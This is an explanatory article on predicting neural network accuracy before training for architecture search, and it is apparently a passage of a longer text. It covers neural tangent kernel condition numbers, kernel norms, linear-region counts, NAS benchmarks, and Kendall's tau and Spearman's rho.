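# Predicting a Neural Network's Accuracy Before Training: Neural Tangent Kernel and Linear-Region Measures

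## Ranking neural networks without training them

A training-free measure is a score computed from a neural network's random starting weights to predict how accurate the network will be after training. Some papers call it a "zero-cost proxy" or a "zero-shot metric". Researchers mainly use it in neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for a good network design within a defined set of candidates. Two families of these measures come from deep learning theory. One is based on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the network's gradients. The other counts linear regions, the pieces into which a network divides its input space.

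Computing a score can take seconds, whereas training a network takes hours or days, so even a fairly crude score would save a lot of computing if it ranked good designs above bad ones often enough. Researchers disagree about whether these scores are that reliable, and about why they work in the cases where they seem to.

### What a network is and what training changes

A network that classifies images passes pixel values through a series of layers and outputs one number per class. The class with the largest number is its answer. A typical layer multiplies the values it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. A convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, slides a small grid of weights (3 by 3, say) across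 the picture, so the same weights apply at every position. A pooling layer has no weights and replaces each small patch by its average or its maximum. A skip connection carries values forward unchanged.

A neural network's architecture consists of its operations, the connections between them, and its width and depth. It does not include the values of the weights.

Those values start out random, and their starting setting is called the initialisation. Gradient descent then improves them. It calculates how much the network's error on some training images would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and a full training run in this literature usually lasts 100 to 200 epochs. Most of the networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values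 inside the network, batch by batch, so that they don't become too large or too small as they pass through the layers.

Training accuracy is the share of training images that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on images not used in training, and is what matters in practice. A network may fit its training images perfectly and still do poorly on new ones, so a search picks among its candidates using a third set of images, the validation set, and leaves the test set for the final check.

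### What it costs to search by training

The reliable way to compare two architectures is to train both. Early neural architecture search (NAS) did this thousands of times. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used one network, the controller, to design others. They had to train each proposed network to convergence, which can take hours, before they could use its accuracy as the controller's reward. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) reported in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that this search used 800 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual hardware for training) for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks instead of four, which would be 11,200 GPU-days.

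Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching only for a cell, a small module that the full network repeats many times, and by searching on a small dataset before moving the result to a large one. Their search used 500 GPUs for four days. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution instead, repeatedly copying a good design with one random change, training the copy, and discarding the oldest design in the pool. The search trained 20,000 models on 450 GPUs in about a week, or 3,150 GPU-days. That is a little under four GPU-hours per candidate, even though each candidate trained for only 25 epochs.

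These figures overstate the advantage of training-free measures, which should be compared with searches that take a few GPU-days, not 2,000. Search had already become much faster by the time the measures appeared. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) placed all the candidate operations on every connection of a single network, as a weighted mixture, and used gradient descent to adjust the mixing weights along with the network's ordinary weights. The search took between 1.5 and 4 GPU-days, and training the winning architecture from scratch took another 1.5.

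Ranking networks without training them is still much faster than training them. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) timed thirteen training-free scores, none of them kernel-based, which took an average of 2.6 seconds per architecture on ordinary processors.

### Test beds with known accuracies

Testing such a measure requires the true accuracies of many architectures, and training them all takes a lot of computation. NAS benchmarks let researchers avoid repeating that work. A research group trains every network in a modest search space (the set of candidate architectures) and publishes the measured accuracies in a table, where other researchers can look them up. To test a measure, researchers compute its score for the architectures in the table and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy.

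*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) is a small and very widely used benchmark. It fixes the network's outer skeleton at three stages of five identical cells each and varies only the cell. A cell has four nodes, and each of the six connections between them has one of five options: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection, or nothing. That gives 5^6 = 15,625 possible cells, though Krishnakumar and colleagues count 6,466 after merging cells with equivalent graphs.

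Dong and Yang trained every cell for 200 epochs on three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has a hundred finer classes, and ImageNet-16-120 is a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels. They used the same training settings for every cell, which they concede may favour some architectures over others.

The best cell in the table reaches 94.37% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Random search, which tries cells at random and keeps the best, averaged 93.70%. Finding a fairly accurate architecture in this space is therefore easy, so how well a measure ranks the whole space is more informative than the accuracy of the one network it picks.

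The first table of this kind, *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019), was much larger. It covers about 423,000 distinct architectures, whose cells have up to seven nodes and nine connections, with three operations to choose from. The researchers trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 only, three times at each of four training lengths, the longest being 108 epochs. The project used more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

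They found that most of the architectures in this space reach 100% training accuracy, yet their test accuracies differ. Whether a network can eventually fit its training images therefore hardly separates the candidates. A trainability score that predicts test accuracy must be related to test accuracy in some other way, perhaps through how quickly the network trains.

The search space of the DARTS paper is too large for a table of every architecture's accuracy. Each network uses two cells, one for ordinary layers and one for layers that shrink the image. Each cell has about a billion possible designs, so there are roughly 10^18 architectures. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) trained about 60,000 of them and fitted regression models to predict the accuracy of the rest. Others call this benchmark NAS-Bench-301.

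A model fitted to training results can estimate an architecture's accuracy better than a table of those results. Training runs of one architecture from different random starts end at slightly different accuracies, and a table records only a few runs. On NAS-Bench-101, Zela and colleagues found that the accuracy from one run differed from the average of the other two by about 0.45 percentage points on average. The error of a model they fitted to the single runs was about a quarter smaller, because the model smooths out the noise across similar architectures. The noise matters most at the top of the ranking, where Ying and colleagues found eleven other architectures within two standard errors of their best one. A fresh set of training runs might well reorder those twelve, so no measure could be expected to rank them correctly.

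The NDS collection (for "network design spaces") covers variation in width and depth that the other benchmarks leave out. For *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) sampled and trained 25,000 networks from each of four standard design spaces, including one based on ResNet, a well-known design with skip connections. They added about 1,000 networks from each of five cell-based spaces in earlier NAS papers, including the DARTS space. In these five spaces, they varied the cell as well as width and depth. Training each network on CIFAR-10 took roughly half a GPU-hour. The collection covers only a sample of each space, but that is enough to compare rankings.

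### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau is the rank correlation used most often here to compare the ranking of architectures by score with their ranking by accuracy. It is the number of pairs of architectures that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for exactly reversed ones, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

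Four invented networks are enough to see how it works.

| Network | Test accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Training-free score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 92% | 2 | 75 | 1 |
| C | 89% | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| D | 80% | 4 | 35 | 3 |

The score orders four of the six pairs correctly (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) and reverses the other two (A and B, C and D), so tau is (4 - 2) / 6, or 0.33. The two mistakes lower tau by the same amount, although A and B are two points apart in accuracy and C and D are nine points apart.

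Spearman's rho, the other common choice, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. Without ties it equals 1 - 6S / (n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of networks and S is the sum of the squared differences between each network's two ranks. In the example every network is off by one place, so S is 4 and rho is 1 - 24/60, or 0.60, while tau is 0.33 for the same two rankings. Rho is usually larger than tau, so a paper can look much more impressive than another only because it reports rho and the other reports tau. The two figures are not directly comparable.

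Tau has the advantage of an easy translation. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the correct order is (1 + tau) / 2:

- A tau of 0.42 means that the score orders 71% of pairs correctly.
- A tau of 0.50 means 75%.
- A tau of 0.09 means about 55%, where coin-flipping would get 50%.

For some measures, a low score should go with high accuracy, so tau is negative if the measure works, and -0.42 is as good as 0.42. For comparison, the best regression models of Zela and colleagues, which required tens of thousands of trained networks, reached a tau of about 0.82 on architectures held out from the fitting. This means they ordered roughly nine pairs in ten correctly, using a version of tau that ignores very small differences in predicted accuracy.

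### Trainability and expressivity

*Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) explains why a network's random starting weights could carry information about its final accuracy. A network can perform well only if it can represent a complex enough function (expressivity) and gradient descent can train it effectively (trainability). Having one property does not guarantee the other. The paper's example is VGG, an older family of image networks, which has far more weights than the ResNet family but usually performs worse and needs more special tricks to train.

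Chen and colleagues measure trainability by the condition number of the neural tangent kernel, which is high when gradient descent learns some directions far more slowly than others. They measure expressivity by counting linear regions, the parts of the input space where a ReLU network computes a single linear function. Neither calculation requires training or labeled images.

A good network may need both to train easily and to be able to represent many kinds of functions, but it doesn't follow that these properties are sufficient, and neither concerns how the network handles new images. A network could have both and still generalise badly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the two measures predict test accuracy, which is why the benchmarks matter so much in this debate.

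Researchers have taken roughly four positions on these measures. Some hold that the measures correlate with accuracy because they capture real properties of an architecture. Others object to the kernel in particular, arguing that a kernel computed at initialisation does not represent the trained network. A third group thinks the measures mostly track network size, so counting the weights (the parameter count) would work about as well and be simpler. Others accept the two underlying ideas but look for better statistics than the condition number and the raw count of regions. One can hold more than one of these views at once, since a measure might reflect something real about a network at initialisation and still correlate with accuracy mostly because of size.

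## The case for the kernel condition number as a measure of trainability

The argument for the condition number starts from a simplified case, a network with extremely wide layers, where a researcher can calculate before training how quickly gradient descent will fit each part of the training data. The calculation uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Chen and colleagues applied the result to networks of ordinary width and used it to rank architectures.

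### The kernel as a table of gradients

Suppose first that the network has a single output. For a given image, the gradient of that output is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the change in the output per small increase in that weight. The NTK of two images is the inner product of their gradients (multiply matching entries, then add up the products):

K(x, x') = g(x) · g(x')

Here g(x) is the gradient for image x. For a batch of m images, the inner products of these gradients form an m × m matrix, with the squared length of each gradient on the diagonal. An off-diagonal entry is large if the same changes to the weights would raise both outputs. It is zero if the changes that move one output do not affect the other.

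The kernel matters for learning because a step that corrects the output for one image also shifts the outputs for the others. Suppose the network trains on squared loss, which is half the sum of the squared errors, each error being the target minus the output. Let r be the list of errors and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One step of gradient descent then works like this:

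1. The weights move by η times the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by the error for its image.
2. The output for image i changes by the inner product of that movement with g(x_i). This equals η times the sum over all images j of K(x_i, x_j) r_j.
3. Each error falls by as much as its output rose, so the new list of errors is r - ηKr.

If K stayed constant from step to step, this rule would predict the whole course of training. K usually changes, because the gradients depend on the weights, which change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, K stays constant throughout training and depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, not on their random draw.

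Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) show why in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey that shares its title with the original paper. They consider a network that has one hidden layer of n units and divides its output by √n. Each weight starts at a size of around 1 but receives updates of around 1/√n. As n grows, each weight moves less, so the gradients hardly change, but the many small movements still add up to a real change in the output. The kernel is also an average over the n random units, so when n is large it comes out nearly the same for every random initialization.

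Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the gap between a wide network and its constant-kernel approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the layer width n grows. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10 with squared loss, and it followed the approximation closely. Most networks in architecture search are much narrower, and a later objection concerns how much their kernels change during training.

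### Why the slowest direction depends on the condition number

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the images that K only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns, and each pattern shrinks independently of the rest. After t steps, the error along pattern i is

r_i(t) = (1 - ηλ_i)^t r_i(0)

With very small steps, this becomes the exponential decay e^(-ηλ_i t) that Jacot and colleagues derived, so patterns with small eigenvalues take longer to disappear than those with large ones.

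A higher learning rate would speed up the slow patterns, but the same rate applies to every pattern. If ηλ_max is greater than 2, then 1 - ηλ_max is below -1, and the error along the fastest pattern changes sign and grows with every step. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2/λ_max. Lee and colleagues needed a slightly stricter limit, 2/(λ_min + λ_max), to prove that wide networks follow the approximation. There is no rigorous limit for networks of finite width, so Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) call 2/λ_max a hypothesis in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*.

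At a learning rate near the cap, say 1/λ_max, each step shrinks the slowest pattern by a fraction λ_min/λ_max, or 1/κ, where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. For large κ, cutting the error in that pattern a hundredfold takes about 4.6κ steps, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed κ as a measure of trainability, with the network becoming untrainable if κ grows without limit.

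For example, suppose the gradients for two images each have length 1 and their inner product is 0.9. The kernel then has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. The eigenvector (1, 1), which represents both outputs being wrong by the same amount in the same direction, has eigenvalue 1.9. The eigenvector (1, -1), which represents them being wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, has eigenvalue 0.1, so the condition number is 19. With a learning rate of 1/1.9, the first kind of error disappears in one step, but the second keeps 94.7% of its size at each step and takes about 85 steps to shrink a hundredfold.

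If the inner product is 0.5 instead, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5 and the condition number is 3. With a learning rate of 1/1.5, the slow error shrinks by a third at each step, and about 11 steps are enough. When two gradients are nearly parallel, almost any change to the weights that raises one output also raises the other, so the network is slow to learn different outputs for the two images.

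The labels determine whether the network needs to produce different outputs for the two inputs. Suppose both outputs start at zero. If both targets are 1, the whole error lies along the fast pattern, and even the kernel with a condition number of 19 fits the data in one step. If the targets are 1 and -1, the whole error lies along the slow pattern. The condition number is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the labels.

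The condition number also depends on the number of images. If the gradients for m images all have length 1 and every pair has the same inner product c, then κ = (1 + (m - 1)c)/(1 - c). When c = 0.9, κ is 19 for two images and 289 for 32, so condition numbers from different batch sizes are not comparable.

Real data show a similar split between one fast pattern and many slow ones. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network with layers 10,000 units wide. The largest was 0.0457 and the next was 0.00108, about 42 times smaller. The leading pattern was almost constant across the images, like (1, 1) in the example, so the network could most easily learn to raise or lower all its outputs together.

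### Computing the score

The procedure of Chen and colleagues is short:

1. Give the network random weights, using Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme for ReLU networks.
2. Pick one batch of 32 training images and compute a gradient for each.
3. Take the inner products of all pairs of gradients, which gives a 32-by-32 kernel matrix.
4. Find the eigenvalues and divide the largest by the smallest.

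They repeat this for three random initialisations. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of training-free measures, defines the score as an average over inputs and initialisations.

An image classifier has one output per class, so each image has one gradient per class. For 32 images and ten classes, the full kernel is a 320 × 320 matrix. Jacot and colleagues showed that in the infinite-width limit, the outputs behave like separate single-output networks with identical kernels. The full kernel then has the same eigenvalues as the 32 × 32 single-output kernel, each repeated ten times, and so the same condition number.

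At ordinary widths, a shortcut for computing the kernel is useful. One option is to take the gradient of the sum of the class outputs, and another is to use only the first class's output. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) bounds the error of the summed version and shows that the two shortcuts agree in distribution at initialisation. Chen and colleagues define the kernel using all the outputs but don't specify how they combine them, so two implementations could disagree.

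On NAS-Bench-201, the kernel condition number has a Kendall's tau of -0.42 with test accuracy. Lower condition numbers therefore tend to go with higher accuracy, as expected, and the measure ranks about 71% of pairs of architectures correctly. Conference slides by Chen and colleagues show that these accuracies are for CIFAR-100. Mok, Na and colleagues (2022) reproduced the result on a sample of 1,000 architectures in *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, but they found that the correlation depends on the set-up and is weaker in other search spaces.

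The scores on the slides also range from below 100 to around 800,000. Taken literally, the highest scores would mean that training takes about 3.7 million steps to cut the slowest-shrinking part of the error a hundredfold. A ranking uses only the order of the scores, so it can still be right even if the theory is badly wrong about the number of steps. It is less robust to noise in the smallest eigenvalue. Two nearly identical images in a batch of 32 have nearly identical gradients, which would push that eigenvalue towards zero for almost any architecture.

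Some evidence suggests that the condition number reflects features relevant to trainability. Among the 10% of NAS-Bench-201 cells with the lowest condition numbers, Chen and colleagues found a large share of 3-by-3 convolutions and many skip connections. Skip connections help gradients flow through a deep network, so cells that contain them should score well on a measure of trainability.

### The mean, the Frobenius norm and the trace

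The condition number is one of several ways to reduce the kernel to a single number. Three others appear in the search literature, and for all three a higher value is supposed to mean a better architecture:

- The mean entry is the sum of all the entries K_ij divided by m².
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(Σ K_ij²). It also equals √(Σ λ_i²).
- The trace norm is the sum of the diagonal entries, Σ K_ii, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

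In *KNAS*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) score networks by the kernel's mean entry. To save computation, they sample 50 weights from each layer instead of using the whole gradient. On 200 architectures from NAS-Bench-201, the score had a Spearman's rho of 0.56 with validation accuracy on CIFAR-100, and repeating the experiment 50 times with fresh samples gave about the same result. The score also had a rho of 0.53 with negative training loss, which supports the idea that it tracks how well the networks fit their training data.

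Their search method still requires some training. It scores 100 random architectures, trains the top 20 or 40 for 20 epochs, and keeps the best. When it trained 40, it reached 71.05% accuracy on CIFAR-100. An ordinary random search reached 71.28% but took 25 times as long, based on the times in their results table.

The theory behind the score supports it less strongly than the correlation does. Xu and colleagues start from a bound on the training error under squared loss. After time t, the total squared error is at most e^(-λ_min t) times its starting value, where λ_min is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, so a larger λ_min guarantees faster learning. They observe that λ_min cannot exceed the kernel's Frobenius norm and conclude that a higher norm should go with faster learning. In practice they compute the kernel's mean entry instead of the norm.

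The conclusion does not follow, because the Frobenius norm sets only an upper limit on the smallest eigenvalue. A kernel with a large norm can still have a smallest eigenvalue close to zero, as the two-image example shows. The table adds the case where the two gradients are perpendicular (inner product 0). In every row, both gradients have length 1 and the learning rate is 1/λ_max.

| Inner product | Eigenvalues | Condition number | Steps for a hundredfold cut | Mean entry | Frobenius norm | Trace norm |
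|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 19 | about 85 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 | about 11 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2 |

The mean entry and the Frobenius norm are both highest for the kernel that learns most slowly, because they mostly reflect the *largest* eigenvalue. In the example, the mean entry is exactly half the largest eigenvalue. On real images, the two should also be closely related whenever the leading pattern is nearly constant, as it was for the handwritten digits.

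Xu and colleagues regard nearly uncorrelated gradients as a bad sign, because the updates for different images would then point in random directions and conflict. But uncorrelated gradients are ideal by the condition number. Each view is right about some pairs of images. Parallel gradients help when two images have the same label, since learning one teaches the network the other, but they get in the way when the labels differ. Neither score can distinguish these cases without labels.

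The trace norm is the same in all three rows, because it depends only on the lengths of the gradients and not on the angles between them. Shu, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *NASI*, (the name stands for "NAS at initialization") choose architectures with a large trace norm, subject to a cap that is meant to keep training stable. Their argument is a bound on the training loss for very wide networks. For m images and n classes, the loss after the first step is at most

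mn²(1 - ηλ_avg) + ε

where λ_avg is the average eigenvalue and ε becomes negligible as the network widens. A larger trace means a larger average eigenvalue, and hence a lower bound.

This bound is too loose to support the ranking by itself. It is the same after one training step as after a thousand. The outputs and labels in the proof all lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed n. Leaving ε aside, the bound is below n only if ηλ_avg is within 1/(mn) of 1, which for 50,000 images and ten classes means within two millionths. Since the learning rate η must also stay below 1/λ_max, the bound can fall below n only if nearly all the eigenvalues are the same.

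The practical score departs further from the theory because Shu and colleagues replace the trace with the squared length of the loss gradient on a single batch, which needs only one gradient calculation. The support for this score is experimental. Their method chose competitive architectures, and it still chose good ones for CIFAR-10 when they gave it random labels or random data, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the architecture. They acknowledge that networks with more weights usually have a larger trace, so the score may depend mainly on the architecture's size.

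The condition number does not depend on the kernel's overall size. This is a gap in the case for it, and a better argument for scores that do reflect size. Doubling every entry of the kernel doubles the mean, the Frobenius norm and the trace, but leaves the condition number unchanged. Jacot and colleagues point out that multiplying the kernel by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that factor. If every architecture trained at its highest stable learning rate, the size of its kernel would not matter and the condition number would be the right summary.

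But Dong and Yang trained every cell in NAS-Bench-201 with the same settings, including the learning rate η. The slowest pattern of error in each network then shrinks at a rate of ηλ_min, so in theory the smallest eigenvalue alone should be a better guide to speed than the condition number. A larger kernel does speed up training in this case, provided that its largest eigenvalue stays below 2/η.

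### From fast fitting to high test accuracy

The theory establishes how fast an infinitely wide network fits its training images under squared loss with a suitably small learning rate. Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead, a loss that penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) explains that a perfect fit under cross-entropy requires infinitely large outputs, so the weights keep moving and the kernel does not stay constant. It also shows that adding a penalty on the weights restores the constant-kernel behaviour. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) likewise treats the kernel's convergence as a regression result that does not hold for classification.

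Even a perfect prediction of training speed would not predict test accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from the paper that proposed the condition number as a measure of trainability. In it, Xiao and colleagues studied how the kernel changes as networks become very deep, which depends on the scale of the starting weights. With small weights, all inputs end up looking alike by the last layer, the gradients become parallel, and the condition number grows exponentially with depth. With large weights, even similar inputs end up looking unrelated, the gradients become perpendicular, and the condition number approaches its ideal value of 1.

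Networks of the second kind train very well but do not generalize. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of finite width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, trying 400 combinations of depth and weight scale. Deep networks with large starting weights all reached perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was around 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The kernel explains this result. If the gradient for each image is perpendicular to all the others, the network can fit every training image without interference, but what it learns from one image does not carry over to any other, including images it has never seen.

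This means that a low condition number does not, in general, imply high accuracy. It does not undermine the tau of -0.42, because the candidates in NAS-Bench-201 differ in their operations, not in the scale of their starting weights, and may never come near that extreme. But the same paper has a less extreme example in a common design choice, averaging over all image positions before the final layer. This multiplies the condition number by the number of positions, unless the starting weights are large. Networks with this averaging often generalise better, but the condition number alone would rank them lower.

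The slowest pattern also may not be worth learning. Jacot and colleagues suggest that patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, and that stopping training early helps partly because it leaves them unlearned. If so, a network with a high condition number might lose little by learning its slowest pattern slowly, and this could even protect it from overfitting. A score based on the smallest eigenvalue would then depend heavily on something that hardly affects test accuracy.

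Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures concern how well a network can fit its training set, and that predicting generalisation from an untrained network seems beyond current theory. They explain the measures' correlation with test accuracy by pointing out that training and test accuracy are strongly correlated in NAS-Bench-201, perhaps because the designers of standard search spaces have already excluded architectures that overfit badly. Shu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use training loss in place of validation loss.

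This explanation is plausible, but it means that the condition number's success depends on the search space as much as on the kernel. Most architectures in NAS-Bench-101 fit their training images perfectly, so the condition number could be linked to accuracy only through training speed, and the theory gives no reason why networks that train faster should do better on new images.

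## The case for counting linear regions as a measure of expressivity

The condition number relates to how quickly a network learns, not to its expressivity, meaning whether it can represent a suitable function. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces joined together, and a function with more pieces can follow a more complicated shape, so counting the pieces is a natural way to measure the network's expressivity.

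### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on (its incoming value is positive) or off. The input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off.

While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, each unit that is on multiplies its value by one, and each unit that is off multiplies its value by zero. Every step in the network is then multiplication by constants and addition, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula (strictly an affine one, because it can include a constant). When the input moves far enough to switch a unit, a different formula applies and a new linear region begins. Networks with skip connections, average pooling or max pooling also divide their input space this way, because the first two operations are linear and max pooling is linear in pieces.

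A network with one input x and three ReLU units is enough to illustrate linear pieces. The first layer computes h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x - 1), and the second layer computes h3 = ReLU(h1 - 2h2 - 0.5).

The unit h1 switches on at x = 0, and h2 at x = 1. Between those points, h1 - 2h2 rises from 0 to 1. Beyond x = 1 it falls, because -2h2 lowers it twice as fast as h1 raises it. It therefore crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, and h3 is on only between those two points.

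| Range of x | h1 | h2 | h3 | Value of h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | off | off | off | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | on | off | off | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | on | off | on | x - 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | on | on | on | 1.5 - x |
| above 1.5 | on | on | off | 0 |

Three units produce five regions here. In a single layer, each unit could switch at only one point on the line, so there would be at most four regions. The fifth region exists because h3 switches twice, which it can do only because the previous layer maps the line to a bent path.

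The table lists activation regions, which much of the literature confuses with linear regions, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. If the network's output is h3 alone, the regions in the first two rows are adjacent and have the same formula (zero), so they form one linear region and the total drops to four. Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and that the two numbers are usually close. Other definitions exist, and Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) note in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that many of them are not equivalent. The scores for ranking architectures use activation patterns, regardless of what they are called.

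### The most regions a network can have, and the number it usually has

Interest in linear regions comes largely from a result about depth. A single layer of n units with d inputs can produce at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For three units and one input this is 1 + 3 = 4, as in the example. With the number of inputs fixed, the total grows only as a power of n.

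Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that extra layers can do far better, and they explain why with the image of folding. In the example, h1 - 2h2 folds the line at x = 1. It gives x and 2 - x the same value (for x between 0 and 1), so whatever the next layer does at one point it also does at the other. A layer with more units can fold the line more often, and folding something already folded multiplies the copies. For L layers of n units each, with n a multiple of d, the best choice of weights gives at least

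(n/d)^(d(L - 1)) × [C(n, 0) + ... + C(n, d)]

regions, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. Take 20 units and one input. In a single layer they can make 21 regions, but in five layers of four they can make at least 4^4 × 5 = 1,280. The absolute ceiling for N units is 2^N, the number of conceivable on-off patterns.

These figures hold for ideal weights, but a training-free measure has to work with random ones. Montúfar and colleagues note that random weights have some chance of matching any such construction, though it may be very small.

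Hanin and Rolnick worked out what happens on average. For a network with N units, d inputs and random weights, they proved that the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)^d / d!

when N is at least d. The constant T depends on the size of the network's gradients and on how tightly the biases (the constants added inside each unit) cluster together. Depth enters only through T, which remains small at initialisation as long as the layers are wide compared with their number. For the total over the whole input space, they argue less formally for N^d / d!, which is roughly what a single layer of N units would have.

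One of their test networks had two inputs and three layers of 32 units, 96 in all. The estimate for it is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and it had about that many before training. A single layer of 96 units would have 4,657. The formula of Montúfar and colleagues guarantees that some setting of the weights gives the same three layers at least 34.7 million regions.

The reason for the gap is easiest to see in a network with one input. A unit adds a break each time its incoming value crosses its threshold, so it adds many breaks only if that value crosses the threshold many times. This requires either very large swings in the value or a threshold placed exactly where small swings happen, and random weights are unlikely to produce either.

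Training doesn't seem to produce many more regions either. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits and counted regions on flat slices through the input space. The count dipped slightly, recovered, and stayed near its starting value over 20 epochs. They then trained networks on a harder task, memorising random labels for random points, where more regions ought to help. The count rose, but never by more than a small constant factor. The number of regions at initialisation is therefore at least a fair guide to the number after training, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge a network before training it.

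Hanin and Rolnick conclude that the typical count "depends mainly on the number of neurons", meaning units, and not on depth, which is less encouraging for the idea that the count identifies good designs. If they are right, even an exact count would give nearly the same score to any two networks with the same number of units, however those units were connected. The exponential advantage of depth, which made regions interesting as a measure of expressivity, would hardly show up in the score. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more with optimisation than with expressivity. *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* (2022) finds that, for a fixed total number of units, shallow networks tend to have *more* regions than deep ones. It proves this for some simple arrangements and supports it with exact counts on others. The three-unit example, with five regions instead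 of four, is an exception because its weights were chosen to produce the extra region.

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem does not cover convolutional networks, because it requires every weight to be separate, and a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position. They expect a similar result to hold but did not verify it. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020) derived the first results for convolutional networks in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They found an exact formula for the maximum number of linear regions of a single convolutional layer, and showed that random weights reach this maximum on average.

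In Xiong and colleagues' simplest example, the input has three pixels and each of the d filters is two pixels wide. Each filter fits in two positions, so there are 2d units, and the number of regions is d³ + d² + d + 1. With eight filters, that makes 585 regions from 16 units. A fully connected layer of 16 units could have up to 697, so sharing weights reduces the number of regions. But the convolutional layer has only 24 parameters, compared with 64 for the fully connected one, so it has about 24 regions per parameter rather than 11. Xiong and colleagues prove that convolutional networks have this kind of advantage more generally, and that deep ones can have exponentially more regions per parameter than shallow ones.

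For deeper convolutional networks, the derivations give only bounds on the maximum number of linear regions, and the bounds are wide. In one example with two layers and 22 units in total, the maximum is between 4,680 and 819,115. Feeding in two billion random points and recording which regions they fell into gave an estimate of 4,822. The derivations also leave out pooling, one of the five operations in NAS-Bench-201, so how many regions the networks in that benchmark typically have is still an open question.

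Even a correct count might not show how complex the function is. Two neighbouring regions count as two even if their linear formulas are almost identical. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) compared the density of regions in trained VGG and ResNet networks with a measure of how much the function varies, and found that density has shortcomings as a measure of how nonlinear these networks are.

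### Counting the patterns in a sample of inputs

Nobody can count the regions of an image classifier directly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). For a network with 100,000 units and that many inputs, the estimate N^d / d! is a number about 6,000 digits long. Chen and colleagues therefore count only the regions that a sample of inputs happens to land in:

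1. Give the network random weights, using Kaiming initialisation.
2. Feed in 5,000 images and record each one's activation pattern across all the ReLU layers.
3. Count the distinct patterns.

They repeat this for three initialisations and average the counts. Unlike the condition number, the count needs no gradients.

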